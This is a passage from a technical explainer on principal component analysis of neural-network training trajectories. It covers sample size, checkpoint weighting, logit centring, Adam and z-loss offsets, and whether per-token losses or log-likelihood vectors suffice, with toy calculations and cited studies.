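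The appendix wording is closer to what sampling theory predicts. PCA needs only $FF^\top$, the matrix of inner products between recorded functions. Each entry, divided by the number of sequences, is an average over sequences, so its sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Going from 16 sequences to 512 makes the error 5.7 times smaller, so the components could shift considerably between the two.

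How much a component shifts also depends on its neighbours. Take two components with eigenvalues $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and suppose sampling adds an error $\varepsilon$ to the off-diagonal entry between them. The components then rotate by an angle $\theta$ with

$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}.$$

An error of 0.5 rotates the components by about 6 degrees when their eigenvalues are 10 and 5, but by 32 degrees when they are 5 and 4.5. A dominant first component can therefore stabilize with a handful of inputs while the third and fourth are still mixing with each other.

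Sixteen sequences also worked well here because all of them came from the same task and had the same format. If a behaviour shows up in only one input out of 200, a random sample of 16 misses it 92% of the time, and even a sample of 512 misses it 8% of the time. We therefore shouldn't assume that 16 inputs are enough for text.

A better test for a new data set is to draw two evaluation sets that share no inputs and run PCA on each, using the same checkpoints. The scores can be compared directly because both analyses have one score per checkpoint for each component, but the loadings refer to different inputs and can't be compared entry by entry. If a component's score curves agree up to sign and scale, the sample is probably large enough for that component. If the curves for two neighbouring components differ between the sets but span the same plane, the components have rotated within that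 plane, and only the plane is worth interpreting.

### Checkpoint spacing is a weight on rows

Carroll and colleagues ran PCA on a combination of two sets of checkpoints, one taken every 100 steps and one spaced evenly in the logarithm of the step. They also ran it on each set separately. The logarithmic set gave components similar to those of the combined set, but the set taken every 100 steps gave fairly different ones. They suggest that different kinds of variation dominate on a linear time scale.

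The checkpoint sets differ greatly in the share of checkpoints they take from early training. By the spacing formula, the first 1,000 of the 150,000 steps contain about 41% of the logarithmic checkpoints, 14% of the combined set and less than 1% of the evenly spaced set. Part of the visible difference between the curves may come from smoothing. Carroll and colleagues smoothed the evenly spaced curves over a width of 3 checkpoints and the others over 20, because the outputs changed so quickly between the first few evenly spaced checkpoints.

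Spacing matters because PCA counts every row equally. Write $f_\tau$ for the recorded outputs at checkpoint $\tau$, and $\delta_\tau$ for its weight, with the weights summing to one. PCA decomposes

$$\sum_\tau \delta_\tau\,(f_\tau-\bar f)(f_\tau-\bar f)^\top,\qquad \bar f=\sum_\tau\delta_\tau f_\tau .$$

Ten checkpoints from a period when the outputs barely change therefore act like ten copies of an input, counting almost as one checkpoint with ten times the weight. Unlike copied inputs, they also pull the mean $\bar f$ towards that period, which changes every other checkpoint's distance from the mean.

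In the toy run from the first section, the first component of the losses had loadings of 0.82 on input A, which the network learned early, and 0.57 on input B, which it learned late. The loadings become 0.88 and 0.47 if the table contains four copies of the first checkpoint, and 0.70 and 0.71 if it contains four copies of the last checkpoint instead. The same training run can therefore produce a component that mostly reflects A or one that reflects both inputs about equally, depending on when checkpoints were saved most often.

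An analyst can correct for unevenly spaced checkpoints by giving each row a weight $\delta_\tau$ proportional to the stretch of training it represents, such as half the distance between its two neighbours. The result approximates PCA over linear time if the distance is measured in steps, and PCA over logarithmic time if it is measured in the logarithm of the step. To apply the weights, the analyst subtracts the weighted mean and multiplies each row by $\sqrt{\delta_\tau}$. A single dense set of checkpoints then supports both analyses, and a component that appears in only one of them depends on how time is measured.

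Saved weights don't record what happened between checkpoints. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) applied PCA to the per-token losses of several language models and found that their paths turned sharply during the same period of training in which the models became much better at using earlier context. The only exception was a one-layer model, which didn't improve in this way. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, used more checkpoints and saw a similar turn, but as a smooth bend. They attribute the sharp corner in the earlier plots to the small number of checkpoints.

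### Sequences from outside the training tasks

All the components that Carroll and colleagues report describe behaviour on a single familiar task. They also measured the loss on new tasks throughout training, but a loss is one number per checkpoint and can't show how the predictions changed. They point out that the same PCA would work on out-of-distribution inputs, but report no components computed that way.

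The formulas give some idea of what such components would contain. Suppose the memorised tasks in the one-number version are again 1 and −1, but the true task is 0.3. After ten pairs with $x=1$ and an average label of 0.3, ridge estimates 0.30 while the memorising predictor gives 1.00. On a new task, more examples don't close this gap, because the memorising predictor converges to the nearest memorised task. The contrast between the two predictors would then extend to late positions and account for far more of the variance. It might become the first component, ahead of general progress.

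Hoogland and colleagues trained a regression transformer with about 50,000 weights, using fresh tasks throughout, and divided the training into stages. In the third and fourth stages, the model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences whose inputs $x_k$ were larger than those in training. An evaluation set containing only typical sequences would show only the improvement.

These two experiments used "out of distribution" in different senses. Carroll and colleagues changed the tasks but kept the inputs ordinary, while Hoogland and colleagues changed the size of the inputs. The label also depends on the model, because sequences with new tasks are ordinary training data for the model that got a fresh task every time. Recording each kind of unusual input as a separate group is therefore safer than mixing them into one out-of-distribution set.

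### The same method on a language model

Hoogland and colleagues also applied trajectory PCA, which they call essential dynamics, to a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text, and recorded its logits on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The first three components explained 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance. For the regression transformer, they recorded predicted values, and the shares were 65%, 8% and 5%.

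These shares are much higher than the 27.5% that the first two components explained in Carroll and colleagues' table, but the runs weren't necessarily simpler. Carroll and colleagues stacked 24 models, so their components also capture differences between models. For example, if two runs each move along a straight line, a single component explains 100% of the variance in each run. If the runs have equal variance and their lines are perpendicular and cross at their midpoints, the stacked table has two components that explain 50% each.

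To interpret the language model's path, Hoogland and colleagues looked for moments when it curved around a fixed point in function space, which they call a form. They found one form at about step 7,000 and another at about step 17,700, and examined the entries of each that lay furthest from the mean. In both the first form and the first principal component, many of the large positive entries were at positions where the next token began with a space and so started a new word, while many of the large negative entries were at positions where it didn't. In the second form, many of the large positive entries were at positions where the current token had appeared earlier in the text and the next token was the same one that had followed it then. Learning to continue such repetitions is a well-known step in how transformers come to use context.

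These findings fit Hoogland and colleagues' separate measurements of the order of learning, but they also reflect the text used. Every token in ordinary prose either starts a word or doesn't, so this distinction could easily dominate a component. At the negative end of the second form, the first five extreme entries were at positions where both the current and the next token were the Unicode replacement character, which software inserts when it can't decode text. A few damaged passages can therefore produce some of the most extreme entries in a pattern that otherwise concerns language.

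The evidence for the forms themselves is limited because it comes from one language-model run, and the search required smoothing the path first. A later version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), divides training into stages using only an estimate of how flat the loss is around each checkpoint, and no longer lists trajectory PCA among its methods.

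### Choosing text for an evaluation set

In a random sample of positions from ordinary text, common tokens supply most of the columns in the table. One can instead sample the same number of positions for each correct next token. With the 5,000-token vocabulary of Hoogland and colleagues' model, ten positions per token make 50,000 positions. A smaller vocabulary splits words into more pieces, so more positions fall inside words. Hoogland and colleagues also expect vocabulary size to affect the early stage of training, when the model learns which token tends to follow which. A contrast between starting and continuing words might therefore weaken under a different vocabulary, even on the same text.

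For studying one particular skill, a targeted set of inputs with a matched comparison set works better than a larger random sample. To track how a model learns common phrases, Hoogland and colleagues collected 1,000 frequent token sequences of each length and compared the loss on their last token with the loss at the same position in ordinary text. This separates progress on those phrases from a general improvement in using context. A trajectory PCA could use the same two groups of inputs, and a component that reflects phrase learning should have much larger loadings on the phrases than on the ordinary text.

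Text inputs need to be long enough to include late token positions, whereas regression models differed most in their first few predictions. A language model can show that it has learned to continue repetitions only after something in the text has repeated. In two of the examples that Hoogland and colleagues print, the repeated tokens are 56 and 32 tokens apart, so a 32-token snippet could contain neither repetition. They measure context use by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. A sensible default is to include early, middle and late positions and examine the loadings for each range separately.

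Many positions from one document are worth much less than the same number from many documents, because they share a topic, an author and a vocabulary. Suppose an evaluation set takes $m$ positions from each document, $n$ in total, and the contributions of two positions in the same document have correlation $\rho$. For estimating an average, such a sample is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

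independent positions. If $\rho$ is 0.01, then 1,000 positions from a single document are worth about 91, while ten positions from each of 100 documents are worth about 917. The entries of $FF^\top$, once divided by the number of positions, are averages of this kind, so it usually pays to add documents before adding positions.

Outputs on training text can change because the network learned something general or because it memorised the passage. Held-out text mostly removes the second possibility, provided that the training data contains no copies of it, so recording outputs on both allows a direct comparison. However, new inputs can still show memorisation of a broader kind. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, the models memorised tasks rather than sequences, and this was clear even on new sequences generated from the training tasks. The equivalent in text would be a new document from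 a website or in a format that is already in the training data. Testing whether a network has specialised to its sources therefore requires holding out whole sources, not just documents.

Because recorded outputs can take new weights later, an analyst doesn't have to settle the mix of domains, such as prose, code and dialogue, in advance. Sort the inputs into groups $g$, by domain, position range or source, and centre their columns over checkpoints. Then store for each group the matrix $G_g=F_gF_g^\top$, divided by the number of inputs in the group. With 2,203 checkpoints, each matrix has fewer than 5 million entries, however much text went into it. For any choice of group weights $\pi_g$, the matrix to decompose is

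$$G=\sum_g\pi_g G_g ,$$

and if $u$ is one of its leading eigenvectors, group $g$ supplies a share $\pi_g\,u^\top G_g u/u^\top G u$ of that component's variance. These shares show, for example, which components persist when code goes from a tenth of the weight to half.

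## Does it matter that softmax ignores a constant added to every logit?

Adding the same constant $a$ to all of an input's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, because a factor of $e^a$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of softmax:

$$\frac{e^{z_c+a}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+a}}=\frac{e^a\,e^{z_c}}{e^a\sum_k e^{z_k}}=p_c .$$

Conversely, if two logit vectors give the same probabilities, the ratio of $e^{w_c}$ to $e^{z_c}$ is the same for every class, so $w$ and $z$ differ by a constant. *AutoTool* (2025), which is about how language models choose tools, proves both directions as a lemma. The predictions therefore determine an input's logits up to a constant offset, which affects PCA of the logits but not the loss.

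### An offset in the toy run

Adding 0, 5 and 10 to every logit at the toy run's first, second and third checkpoints leaves every probability and every loss unchanged. The correct-class logit becomes 0, 8, 16 on input A and 0, 5, 12 on input B. The four wrong-class logits, which were all 0 at every checkpoint, each become 0, 5, 10.

The table's sum of squares after centring over checkpoints rises from 20.7 to 400.7, and the first component now explains 99.9% of it. Its loadings are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.35 on the three classes of A and 0.42, 0.35 and 0.35 on those of B. If we split each input's loadings into their mean over classes and the remainder, the means account for 97% of the squared loadings. The component mostly reflects all the logits rising together, which does not affect the predictions.

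The remedy is to multiply each input's logits by the matrix

$$P=I-\frac{1}{C}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top ,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of $C$ ones. This subtracts the mean over classes. Since $P\mathbf 1=0$, the centred logits of $z+a\mathbf 1$ are those of $z$, and because $P$ sends only constant vectors to zero, it removes nothing that softmax uses. On input A at checkpoint 3, both (16, 10, 10) and the original (6, 0, 0) become (4, −2, −2). The first component of the centred table explains 97.1% of the variance again, with loadings of 0.77, −0.39 and −0.39 on A and 0.27, −0.13 and −0.13 on B.

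Large tables don't need a centred copy. The inner product of two centred logit vectors is $z\cdot z'-C\,\bar z\,\bar z'$, where $\bar z$ is the mean logit, so saving one mean per input and checkpoint is enough to correct $FF^\top$ afterwards. Plotting the mean logits separately can also reveal numerical problems. Some kernel reductions use the sum of the logits, which depends only on this mean.

Centring can fail if the logits have already been rounded. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first class has a probability of 0.142, but this falls to 0.091 if its logit rounds to 128. Centring can't recover the lost 0.5, so it has to be done before the logits are saved at low precision.

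Some models soft-cap their logits just before softmax, replacing each logit $z$ by $s\tanh(z/s)$ to keep it between $-s$ and $s$. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) explains that adding a constant to every logit before this step does change the predictions. With $s=30$, logits of 0 and 10 become 0 and 9.6. Adding 30 first gives 30 and 40, which become 22.8 and 26.1, so the gap shrinks from 9.6 to 3.3. For such a model, the logits to record and centre are the ones after the cap.

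### Centred logits and log-probabilities

A log-probability is a logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

$$\log p_c=z_c-\log Z,\qquad Z=\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

$\log Z$ is the same for every class, so centring over classes removes it. Class-centred log-probabilities therefore equal class-centred logits ($P\log p=Pz$), and the log-probabilities of all classes are enough to compute the centred logits.

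Statisticians know this as the centred log-ratio transform. It comes from compositional data analysis, which deals with shares of a whole, such as the minerals in a rock. The transform divides each share by the geometric mean of all the shares and takes the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{clr}(p)_c=\log\frac{p_c}{\left(\prod_k p_k\right)^{1/C}} .$$

At checkpoint 2, the probabilities on input A are 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045, with a geometric mean of 0.123. The logs of their ratios to that mean are 2, −1 and −1. Subtracting the mean logit from the logits 3, 0 and 0 gives the same values. The difference between any two entries is the log-odds of one class against the other. Computing the transform from logits is safer because a probability that has rounded to zero has no finite logarithm.

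Uncentred log-probabilities are also unchanged by a constant added to every logit, but their exponentials sum to one for each input, whereas class-centred outputs average zero. On input A, the correct class goes from −1.10 to −0.09 to −0.005, while each wrong class goes from −1.10 to −3.09 to −6.00. PCA of all six log-probability columns gives a first component that explains 97.9% of the variance, with loadings of 0.14 on A's correct class and −0.67 on each of its wrong classes. The wrong classes account for 96% of the squared loadings, compared with a third after class-centring. Both components describe the network becoming more confident, but the log-probability component mainly shows a fall in the wrong classes, while the class-centred component mainly shows a rise in the correct class.

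### Where offsets come from

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to logit $c$ is $p_c-y_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero over classes, so the loss has zero slope along a common shift of the logits. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) shows that the curvature along this shift is also zero, so the loss does not directly change the mean logit or restore it after it moves. But training updates the weights, which can move the mean logit as a side effect.

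In a language model, the final hidden state $h$ is a vector computed from the text so far, and the unembedding matrix has one row $e_c$ per token. Logit $c$ is the inner product $e_c\cdot h$, so the mean logit is $\mu\cdot h$, where $\mu$ is the mean row. The gradient for row $c$ is $(p_c-y_c)h$, and these gradients also sum to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) conclude in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, never changes $\mu$. The mean logit can still change because $h$ does. For example, if $\mu$ is (0.1, 0) and $h$ moves from (1, 5) to (5, 1), the mean logit rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

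This effect is small with a large vocabulary. Stollenwerk and colleagues randomly initialize their 50,304 rows with a typical length of 1, so the mean row has length about 0.0045. With three classes, it would be about 0.58.

Under Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, the rows' steps don't cancel. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so on the first step every weight moves by about the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. With three equally likely classes and a hidden state consisting of the single number 1, the gradients for the rows are −2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the steps are $\eta$, $-\eta$ and $-\eta$, so the mean row moves by $-\eta/3$. With 50,000 tokens and a single training position, every row but one moves by $-\eta$, and the mean moves by almost as much. Later in training, the squares of these estimates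 are roughly proportional to each token's frequency, so the rows for rare tokens take larger steps relative to their gradients, and the steps still don't cancel.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the result in models with 125 million weights trained on 20 billion tokens. Under Adam, the mean row had length 2.14, or 82% of the average row length. Its length was 0.11 under their Coupled Adam, which uses one shared estimate for all tokens, and 0.01 when they trained this matrix with plain gradient descent and momentum. With a hidden state of length 28, the mean logit could reach 60, 3 and 0.3 respectively. Separate Adam runs on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens ended with lengths of 1.10, 1.58 and 2.14, so the shift probably keeps growing during training. These models also use the same matrix to represent their input tokens, which adds gradients that needn't sum to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk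 suspect this explains the small shift that remains under Coupled Adam, but they didn't test it.

Weight decay multiplies every row by a number slightly below 1 at each step, which shrinks the mean row by the same factor. With plain gradient descent, a decay of 0.0001 per step would shrink the mean row by 63% over 10,000 steps. With Adam, the updates keep moving the mean row while the decay shrinks it. In models with 16 million to 221 million weights, Stollenwerk and colleagues found that this amount of decay did not stop the mean logit from diverging at high learning rates.

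They also tried subtracting the mean row of the output matrix from every row after each step. If the matrix is separate from the input embeddings, this doesn't change any other weights or any predictions, apart from rounding. Two training runs can therefore make identical predictions at every step while their raw logits have different principal components.

An offset can also have a pattern over inputs, since $\mu\cdot h$ depends on the text. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes a related effect for a fixed-kernel network trained to fit target logits. Adding a constant to all the target logits of a training input shifts all the outputs on another input equally, by an amount that depends on the kernel. The predictions stay the same, but the shifts could look like a meaningful mode over inputs.

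### Penalties on the softmax denominator

Many training recipes limit the offset by adding a penalty called z-loss, $\lambda(\log Z)^2$, to the cross-entropy. Adding $a$ to every logit adds $a$ to $\log Z$, so the penalty changes even though the predictions don't. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) derives the penalty's gradient with respect to the logits, which is $2\lambda\log Z$ times the vector of probabilities. The entries of this gradient sum to $2\lambda\log Z$, which is the penalty's derivative along a common shift. Cross-entropy has no gradient in that direction to oppose it, so even a small $\lambda$ can control the offset.

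Z-loss does not make the mean logit zero, however. When $\log Z=0$, the logits equal the log-probabilities, whose mean over classes is at most $-\log C$. In the toy run, the mean logit on input A would fall from −1.10 to −2.09 to −4.00 even if the penalty were zero at every checkpoint. Stollenwerk and colleagues observed negative mean logits in models trained with z-loss. Kim uses the target $\log Z=\log C$, which gives no penalty when all the logits are zero, but the mean logit still falls as predictions become more confident. Raw logits from a model trained with z-loss are therefore close to log-probabilities, up to a constant, and they still need to be centred over classes if the analysis is to match one of centred logits.

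### Four operations called centring

"Centring" can refer to any of four operations. The examples below use the toy run with the added offset.

| Operation | Numbers before | Numbers after | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over classes | A's three logits at checkpoint 3: 16, 10, 10 | 4, −2, −2 | The offset of each input at each checkpoint |
| Over checkpoints | A's correct-class logit over the run: 0, 8, 16 | −8, 0, 8 | The average recorded function |
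| Over inputs | Correct-class logits of A and B at checkpoint 3: 16, 12 | 2, −2 | Whatever all inputs have in common at that checkpoint |
| Double centring of squared distances | From the first of the points 0, 8, 16 to each of them: 0, 64, 256 | 64, 0, −64 | The dependence on where the origin lies |

Centring over checkpoints, as trajectory PCA does, only shifts the wrong-class columns from 0, 5, 10 to −5, 0, 5. Centring over inputs would remove the offset in this example, because the offset is the same on both inputs, but it would also remove any learning that the inputs share.

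Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, centre over inputs. They represent each of 552 language models by a list $\ell$ of the log-probabilities it gives to $N$ fixed responses, and subtract the list's mean. The squared distance between two models then splits into two parts:

$$\lVert\ell_i-\ell_j\rVert^2=\lVert\xi_i-\xi_j\rVert^2+N(\bar\ell_i-\bar\ell_j)^2 ,$$

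where $\bar\ell$ is the mean and $\xi$ the centred list. Between checkpoints 1 and 3 of the toy run, the squared distance is 1.934, and the difference in means accounts for 1.907 of it. Centring the losses over inputs would therefore remove nearly all the distance between the untrained and the trained network. Oyama and colleagues show that centred and uncentred distances approximate the same divergence if the models are close enough to a common reference distribution, but they didn't compare the two versions empirically. The start and end of a training run are unlikely to be that close.

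Double centring applies to a matrix $D$ of squared distances between checkpoints. It subtracts the mean of each row and each column, adds back the overall mean and multiplies by −1/2:

$$G=-\tfrac12\,JDJ,\qquad J=I-\frac1T\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top .$$

For ordinary Euclidean distances, double centring gives $FF^\top$, where $F$ is the table centred over checkpoints. It therefore has the same effect as centring the table over checkpoints. It can't remove offsets that are already in the distances, so any centring over classes has to be done before the distances are computed. Oyama and colleagues use "doubly centered" for a different operation, in which they subtract means over both texts and models from their lists.

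### Which mean, when there are 50,000 classes?

The projection $P$ gives every class the same weight, so in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the mean depends mostly on tokens to which the model assigns very low probability in the given context. Suppose 100 tokens are plausible after some text and together have 99% of the probability, and the logits of the other 49,900 fall by 5 during training. The predictions barely change, since the plausible tokens go from 99% to 99.99%. But the uniform mean falls by 4.99, so in the centred table the plausible logits each rise by 4.99 and the others fall by 0.01. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they can't determine whether the plausible logits rose or the others fell. The choice of mean determines which one the loadings show.

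This change adds 2,495 to the sum of squares. Raising a single token's logit by 5 adds only 25, even if that token goes from a probability of 20% to 97%. Weighting tokens by probability reverses the order. With weights $w_c$ that sum to one, the analyst subtracts $\sum_k w_kz_k$ and also multiplies each squared deviation by $w_c$. This corresponds to the metric

$$M=\mathrm{diag}(w)-ww^\top ,$$

for which $M\mathbf 1=0$, so it too ignores offsets. If the weights are the probabilities before each change, the fall in the implausible tokens now contributes 0.25 and the rise in the single token contributes 4. Both steps are necessary. Subtracting the weighted mean but adding up squares with equal weight would give the implausible tokens a total of about 1.2 million.

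When the weights are the model's current probabilities, $M$ is the curvature matrix of the cross-entropy loss. But these probabilities change during training, and PCA requires the same weights at every checkpoint. One option is to average each token's probability over the run. Using only the last checkpoint's probabilities would give little weight to tokens that were probable only early in training.

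### Centring before a low-rank analysis

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, used class-centred log-probabilities to compare prompts instead of checkpoints. Each row of their table corresponds to the beginning of a text, and each column to a continuation paired with a possible next token. Each entry is the log-probability of that token after both pieces of text, minus the mean log-probability over the vocabulary. For the trained models they tested, a low-rank table approximated the original well. In OLMo-7b, which has 7 billion weights, the $i$-th singular value fell roughly as $i^{-0.54}$. For an untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1b, the exponent was about −0.37, which they don't count as low-rank structure.

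The reason for centring is theoretical. Golowich and colleagues prove that such tables have rank at most $d$ exactly when a simple model with a state of $d$ numbers can generate the same text. In this model, each new token changes the state by a linear map, and the logits are a linear function of the state. Centring subtracts the mean logit, which is also linear in the state, whereas uncentred log-probabilities subtract $\log Z$, which is not. Without centring, each continuation would contribute its own nonlinear term, so $m$ continuations could raise the rank from $d$ to as much as $d+m$. Input A in the toy run is a small example. Its logits move along a straight line and need one component, while its log-probabilities follow a curve and need two. The second component explains only 0.8% of the variance.

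Golowich and colleagues say that centring log-probabilities makes little difference in practice. This doesn't imply that centring is optional for raw logits, which, unlike log-probabilities, can contain an offset. The follow-up *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) again uses mean-centred logits and describes them as having much more structure than the raw probabilities.

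Full logit tables were too large to store, so Golowich and colleagues kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. Results were similar with 200 tokens or with 50 random ones. Their definition subtracts the mean logit over the whole vocabulary (around 100,000 tokens in some models), so a change in the omitted tokens can shift all 50 kept columns together. An analyst who keeps a subset for trajectory PCA can centre again over the kept tokens, which removes this shared shift and preserves the differences between their logits.

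## Are per-token losses enough, or is the whole output distribution needed?

A per-token loss is one number for each position in a text, however large the vocabulary. Training code already computes it, and a few megabytes can hold millions of them. But it depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. The predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both have a loss of 0.693, although they differ completely on the other two classes. If a network moved from one prediction to the other during training, its loss on that input would stay constant, so PCA of the losses would not show the change.

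Other inputs may reveal the change. Suppose the network makes the same prediction in four similar contexts, and the classes that follow are 1, 1, 2 and 3. We replace the two predictions with (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.01, 0.49) to keep the losses finite. The losses are (0.69, 0.69, 0.71, 4.61) for the first prediction and (0.69, 0.69, 4.61, 0.71) for the second. The mean is 1.68 in both cases, so an ordinary loss curve wouldn't distinguish them, but the individual losses differ in the last two contexts.

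### Losses as a sample of the full table

This example generalises. Write $a_\tau(c\mid x_i)$ for the log-probability of token $c$ after context $x_i$ at checkpoint $\tau$, centred over checkpoints. PCA of the losses uses only the value at the observed token $y_i$. If $y_i$ is a random draw from the true distribution of next tokens, $p_0(c\mid x_i)$, the expected inner product between checkpoints $\sigma$ and $\tau$ is

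$$\mathbb E\big[(FF^\top)_{\sigma\tau}\big]=\sum_i\sum_c p_0(c\mid x_i)\,a_\sigma(c\mid x_i)\,a_\tau(c\mid x_i).$$

The right-hand side is the inner product for the full table of log-probabilities, with each token weighted by how often it actually follows that context. A loss table is therefore a random sample of the full table's columns. With enough positions, both tables give nearly the same scores for the leading components, so losses work nearly as well for plotting the path of training. The loss table's loadings are less complete, because they cover only one token at each position.

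The weights $p_0$ also determine what a larger sample can't recover. In arithmetic, only one answer is correct, so $p_0$ gives every wrong answer a weight of zero. A network could shift probability from one wrong answer to another without changing its losses, however many sums the evaluation set contains. Less is lost with ordinary text, because many contexts allow several continuations and different passages contain different ones.

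### PCA of per-token losses

Catherine Olsson and colleagues used this method in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and traced it to a 2010 paper by Erhan and colleagues on pre-training. They recorded each model's loss on one randomly chosen token from each of 10,000 passages of 512 tokens, using the same tokens for every model. Taking one token per passage avoids correlations between positions in the same document. They combined 200 checkpoints from each of 12 small transformers, with one to six layers, into a table of 2,400 rows. A separate table held 14 or 15 checkpoints from each of six larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion weights.

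The paths of the deeper models turned sharply as the difference between their losses at the 50th and 500th tokens rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms). In the same period, the models formed induction heads, which are attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier positions) that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. The paper places the change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, although its description of the small models gives 1 to 3 billion.

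For the larger models, the coincidence is weaker evidence because they had so few checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. A one-layer model then went through the same abrupt change, and a two-layer model did so earlier than before. This supports the view that the turn reflects a change in behaviour, though it doesn't show that induction heads account for everything that changed.

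They also used the loss vectors to compare the change during training with the effect of removing attention heads. They subtracted the loss vector at the start of the change from the one at the end and scaled the result to unit length. Then they removed heads one at a time and measured how far each removal moved the losses along this direction. In a six-layer model without feed-forward layers, removing one head that was not an induction head had an effect similar to reversing the change. They do not explain this head's effect.

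A rise in the loss on one token doesn't show which other token gained the probability. In Olsson and colleagues' examples from the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model became better during the change at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier, and worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", which had previously come before "Dursley". They explain that the model now expected "Dursley" again. The higher loss on "Potter" fits this explanation, but checking it requires the probability of "D", the token that begins "Dursley", at the same position.

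*How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* applies the method to a one-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 113. The model trained on 80% of the sums for 500 epochs, and the PCA used its losses on a fixed subset of the rest. The network first memorised its training sums, while its losses on the others stayed high. The PCA path changed direction when the validation loss fell sharply to zero. The ordinary validation curve already shows this drop, so the experiment checks the method but doesn't reveal anything new. Each sum also has only one correct answer, so the losses can't show how the network's wrong answers changed before it learned the rule. Recording all 113 outputs for every sum would show those changes, and would be easy here.

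Individual token losses can reveal more than either their mean or their principal components. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) describes a collection of one million token-loss trajectories from language-model training. In each plotted trajectory, the loss drops within a fairly short period. These drops happen at widely different times, while the average loss falls smoothly. The researchers chose the plotted examples for their strong signal, taking five from each of ten intervals of training. We can therefore tell from them that such drops occur throughout training, but not what share of all tokens has one.

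PCA does not generally separate such drops, as it mixed the two halves of the data in the first section's example. One has to look at the columns themselves to find out when each token was learned.

### One number for each text

A log-likelihood vector is more compressed than a loss vector. For each text $x$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it contains the sum

$$\ell(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

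which is minus the sum of the per-token losses. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues, 2025) uses these vectors to compare models from different developers. Such models often split text into tokens differently, so their per-token losses don't line up. The probability of a whole text is still comparable.

Summing also discards information. In the *Harry Potter* passage, the better prediction of "Dursleys" and the worse prediction of "Potter" would partly cancel. Checkpoints of a single run normally share a tokeniser, so there is usually no reason to store only the sum.

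### Why half the variance estimates a divergence

The distance between two log-likelihood vectors has an interpretation in terms of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)$ is the average number of extra nats needed to encode text from $p$ with a code designed for $q$. It is zero only if the distributions are equal, and it generally differs from $\mathrm{KL}(q,p)$.

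Let $d(x)=\log p(x)-\log q(x)$ be the difference in log-likelihood, so that the divergence is the mean of $d$ over texts from $p$. Because $q=pe^{-d}$ and the probabilities in $q$ sum to one,

$$1=\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-d}\big]\approx 1-\mathbb E_p[d]+\tfrac12\mathbb E_p[d^2].$$

The mean of $d$ is therefore about half the mean of $d^2$. For small differences, the square of the mean is negligible beside the mean of the squares, so $\mathbb E_p[d^2]$ is nearly the variance, and

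$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(d).$$

An evaluation set usually comes from some distribution $p_0$ other than the two models. If $p_0$ is close to both, using it to compute the variance changes the result only by terms of third order in the differences. The same substitution doesn't work for the mean of $d$, which under $p_0$ is $\mathrm{KL}(p_0,q)-\mathrm{KL}(p_0,p)$. This is zero whenever the two models fit the text equally well, as the two predictions with a mean loss of 1.68 did.

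With $N$ texts, and with each log-likelihood vector centred over texts to give $\xi$, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)\approx\frac{1}{2N}\lVert\xi_p-\xi_q\rVert^2 .$$

Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues reach the same result by placing all the models in one exponential family around $p_0$, where the covariance of the log-likelihood differences determines the divergence between neighbours. They also centre the table over models, which moves the origin but leaves every distance unchanged.

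For a coin with $p=(0.5,0.5)$ and $q=(0.6,0.4)$, the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.0204, close to half the variance of $\log(p/q)$ under $p$, which is 0.0206.

### Where the estimate fails

If $q$ is instead $(0.99,0.01)$, half the variance is 2.64. The true divergence is 1.61 from $p$ to $q$ and 0.64 from $q$ to $p$, so the estimate is larger than both and doesn't show that they differ. This matters for training runs because the first and last checkpoints are usually far apart.

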